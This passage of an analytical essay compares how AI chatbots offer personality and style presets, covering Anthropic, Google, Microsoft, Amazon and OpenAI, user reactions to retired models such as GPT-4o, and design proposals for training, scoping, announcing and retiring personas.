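Anthropic is removing the menu of styles from its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes a style as a way to control how Claude formats and delivers its answers. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, the Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles will be removed, and Learning will become a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. Styles that users wrote will also become skills, but they will stay off until the user enables them, after which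 the user can type a command to use one in a chat. Users' own styles can become skills because they are only text. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it also trained Claude to perform the styles it supplied.

Google (2026) announced in September that Gemini would follow saved instructions about tone and formatting across Slides, Sheets, Gmail and other Workspace products. Because users describe the tone themselves, Google has no fixed list of personas to train for here, though it may still train Gemini to follow such instructions in general.

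Microsoft's Copilot had an option called Real Talk, which the company introduced as "a collaborative model that challenges assumptions with care". "Model" could mean separate weights or just a manner of conversation. Windows Latest's *Microsoft rolls out Real Talk for Copilot worldwide* (2026) describes labels for "depth" and "writing style" in the reasoning that Real Talk displayed. Microsoft declined to explain the labels, so outsiders can't tell which of the five methods Real Talk used. Microsoft is more specific about another option, Think Deeper, which runs on reasoning models from OpenAI, according to the company's support page.

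Microsoft had ended Copilot's Real Talk mode by early March 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026) reports that the company said the mode had always been an experiment and that it would bring what it had learned "into Copilot more broadly". That amounts to deliberately spreading a setting's behavior into the default. Copilot could improve if it corrects more mistakes, but it may also argue more with people who never chose Real Talk.

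Amazon gives its Alexa+ assistant four styles: Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Each combines five qualities, such as formality and directness, and Amazon promises that a style changes Alexa's tone "without changing her capabilities". Amazon has not disclosed how it produces the styles. Alexa+ combines more than 70 language models, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon customizes next-gen Alexa model with personality styles*. If several of them generate the answers people hear, Amazon has to make Sassy sound the same on each one, but a verbal habit trained into one model would appear only in that model's answers.

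### What OpenAI's promise covers

OpenAI makes a promise similar to Amazon's. On its help page, it tells users that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, and that it "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". OpenAI also says that if someone using Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, the code will be clear and functional, without Friendly's usual conversational style.

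All of this concerns the effect of choosing a setting, which changes the model's instructions but not its weights. The help page doesn't mention training, which does change the weights. Even if the promise about capabilities and safety rules is true for every user, the default personality could still pick up a habit from training meant for another option.

OpenAI can easily keep its promise about capabilities when users choose a personality, if the promise means that every personality gets the same model and tools. It can also give every personality the same safety rules, but the model may follow them more reliably under some prompts than others. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published safety results for each preset.

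The claim that a personality affects only communication is the hardest to support. Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt changed several test scores. They used other models and a much more insistent prompt, so their figures don't carry over to Friendly, but the result is a good reason to test the claim before making it.

Two more sets of OpenAI's sample answers differ in content as well as tone. In one, a user says that someone read their message an hour ago and asks whether they are overthinking the silence. With the Professional setting, the chatbot answers that they probably are, while with Efficient it answers that they can't conclude anything without more data.

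In another sample, the user requests a text adventure game set in space. The default personality's introduction mentions combat and a way to save the game. Cynical's omits saving, and Friendly's omits combat. The personality may not have caused these differences, since a model can write different games from the same prompt. To find out, OpenAI would have to request the game many times under each personality and compare the programs.

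In an example on the help page, the Friendly personality is asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket and replies that the user might end up with "a fuzzy chaos gremlin". This single undated example can't show that the Nerdy training had any influence, and a question about a raccoon could easily prompt the comparison anyway. But the page doesn't tell Friendly users who keep seeing gremlins that training for a different personality might be the cause.

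### What users notice and want

The strongest public reactions have followed the removal of whole models. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical, as Krishna and colleagues recall. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and says the feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it pointed users to the Friendly personality setting and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

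*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a user revolt caused partly by the newer model's less warm personality. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) reports that fans in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors. GPT-4o remained available to developers, but those fans found that version less communicative than the one they had been using. So users could perceive different personalities even in two versions of GPT-4o.

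The 0.1% figure may understate how much people wanted GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it for paying users, and if the percentage is of all users, that total includes many people who couldn't select it. It can also be a large group, since 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people.

Users reacted similarly when GPT-5.1 was retired in March 2026. On OpenAI's forum, the person who started the thread *The New Models Feel Corporate* felt "talked at, not with" by the other models. A user in *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking* had relied on the model for creative work and for dealing with trauma, and called a stable personality critically important. The Friendly preset remained available throughout, so it evidently didn't preserve what these users missed. However, forum posts come from the people who care most, so they can't show how common the feeling is.

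Some users of Real Talk also described losing more than a tone. In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, Round Cat Rawlins (2026) wrote that the mode had admitted gaps in its knowledge and exposed flaws in an argument, and that ordinary Copilot couldn't replicate these capabilities. This is one person's account, but it shows that a user can value a personality for the same things that a company promises a personality won't change.

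There seems to be no published account of how Nerdy's users reacted when OpenAI moved them to the default. OpenAI had just retired GPT-5.1 and changed the phrasing of GPT-5.3 Instant, so these users saw several changes in one week. Nerdy's share of ChatGPT's responses suggests that more than a few people used it, but its removal attracted far less attention than GPT-4o's.

There also seem to be no public surveys of how people use personality options. OpenAI told reporters that its November 2025 presets reflected what it had learned about how people naturally steer the model, according to The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT*. But it hasn't published figures on how many people choose each preset, how long they keep it or whether they notice when it changes.

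A ChatGPT personality applies to every conversation in the account, which may not suit some users. After a weekend with the new dials, TechRadar's reviewer liked a combination of warm, enthusiastic and cynical, but wanted different personalities for different chats (*ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*). OpenAI had already acknowledged in *GPT‑5.1* that preferences vary "even from conversation to conversation".

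### Design choices and their costs

A company can reduce the spread of traits between personas by training fewer of them. If it trains all seven options on a menu, each could affect the other six, so there are 7 × 6 = 42 possible effects to check. If it trains only two and uses prompts for the rest, there are 2 × 6 = 12. The prompted personas will be less stable, so the company should reserve training for those that users rely on most and that prompts handle worst.

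A company can also limit where a persona applies. Amazon lets customers choose a style for each device. It requires extra security checks to activate Sassy and makes that style unavailable when Amazon Kids is on. ChatGPT could let users set a personality for one conversation or project, and drop the persona's text from the prompt when someone asks a medical question. This would reduce errors caused by the text, but not those already in the weights. The drawback is that the voice would change abruptly, perhaps when a worried user most wants the familiar one.

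Companies could notify users when the model changes, as well as when the personality menu does. OpenAI's help page already shows answers to nine questions under seven personalities, 63 in all. The company could regenerate these answers with each update and publish the old and new versions side by side. Users would see a shift in warmth or length, though 63 answers are far too few to reveal a rare tic. With five style changes in less than four months, frequent notices would become tiresome, so a company might alert users only when their own preset had changed noticeably.

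Companies also need a plan for retiring personas. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. Its release note for Nerdy gives no date in advance. In the January notice about GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to be clear about "what’s changing and when". The Nerdy note explains what was changing but gives only general reasons and doesn't mention goblins. Users might have accepted the loss more easily if OpenAI had given the real explanation, although it may not have known the full explanation by then.

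The company could also have offered Nerdy's users a choice between the default and Quirky, which is more like Nerdy. Or it could have given them the Nerdy prompt to paste into their custom instructions, much as Anthropic suggests to people who lose a default style. That would preserve some of the persona with very little effort. But if training has tied a tic to that prompt, pasting it back could revive the tic, and the company would no longer control the text. Testing a newly worded prompt and then publishing it would be safer.

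Finally, the company should promise users only what it can deliver. A help page could read: "Every personality has the same tools and safety rules. Your choice can affect emphasis and advice as well as tone. All personalities share one model, so an update meant for one can change the others." The last sentence may worry people who can do nothing about it, so the company should also say what it will check. For example, it could promise to report any preset whose rate of agreeing with users' mistakes rises by 2 percentage points or more. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in one preset takes about 3,800 answers from each version of the model, or about 54,000 answers per update for seven presets and two versions.
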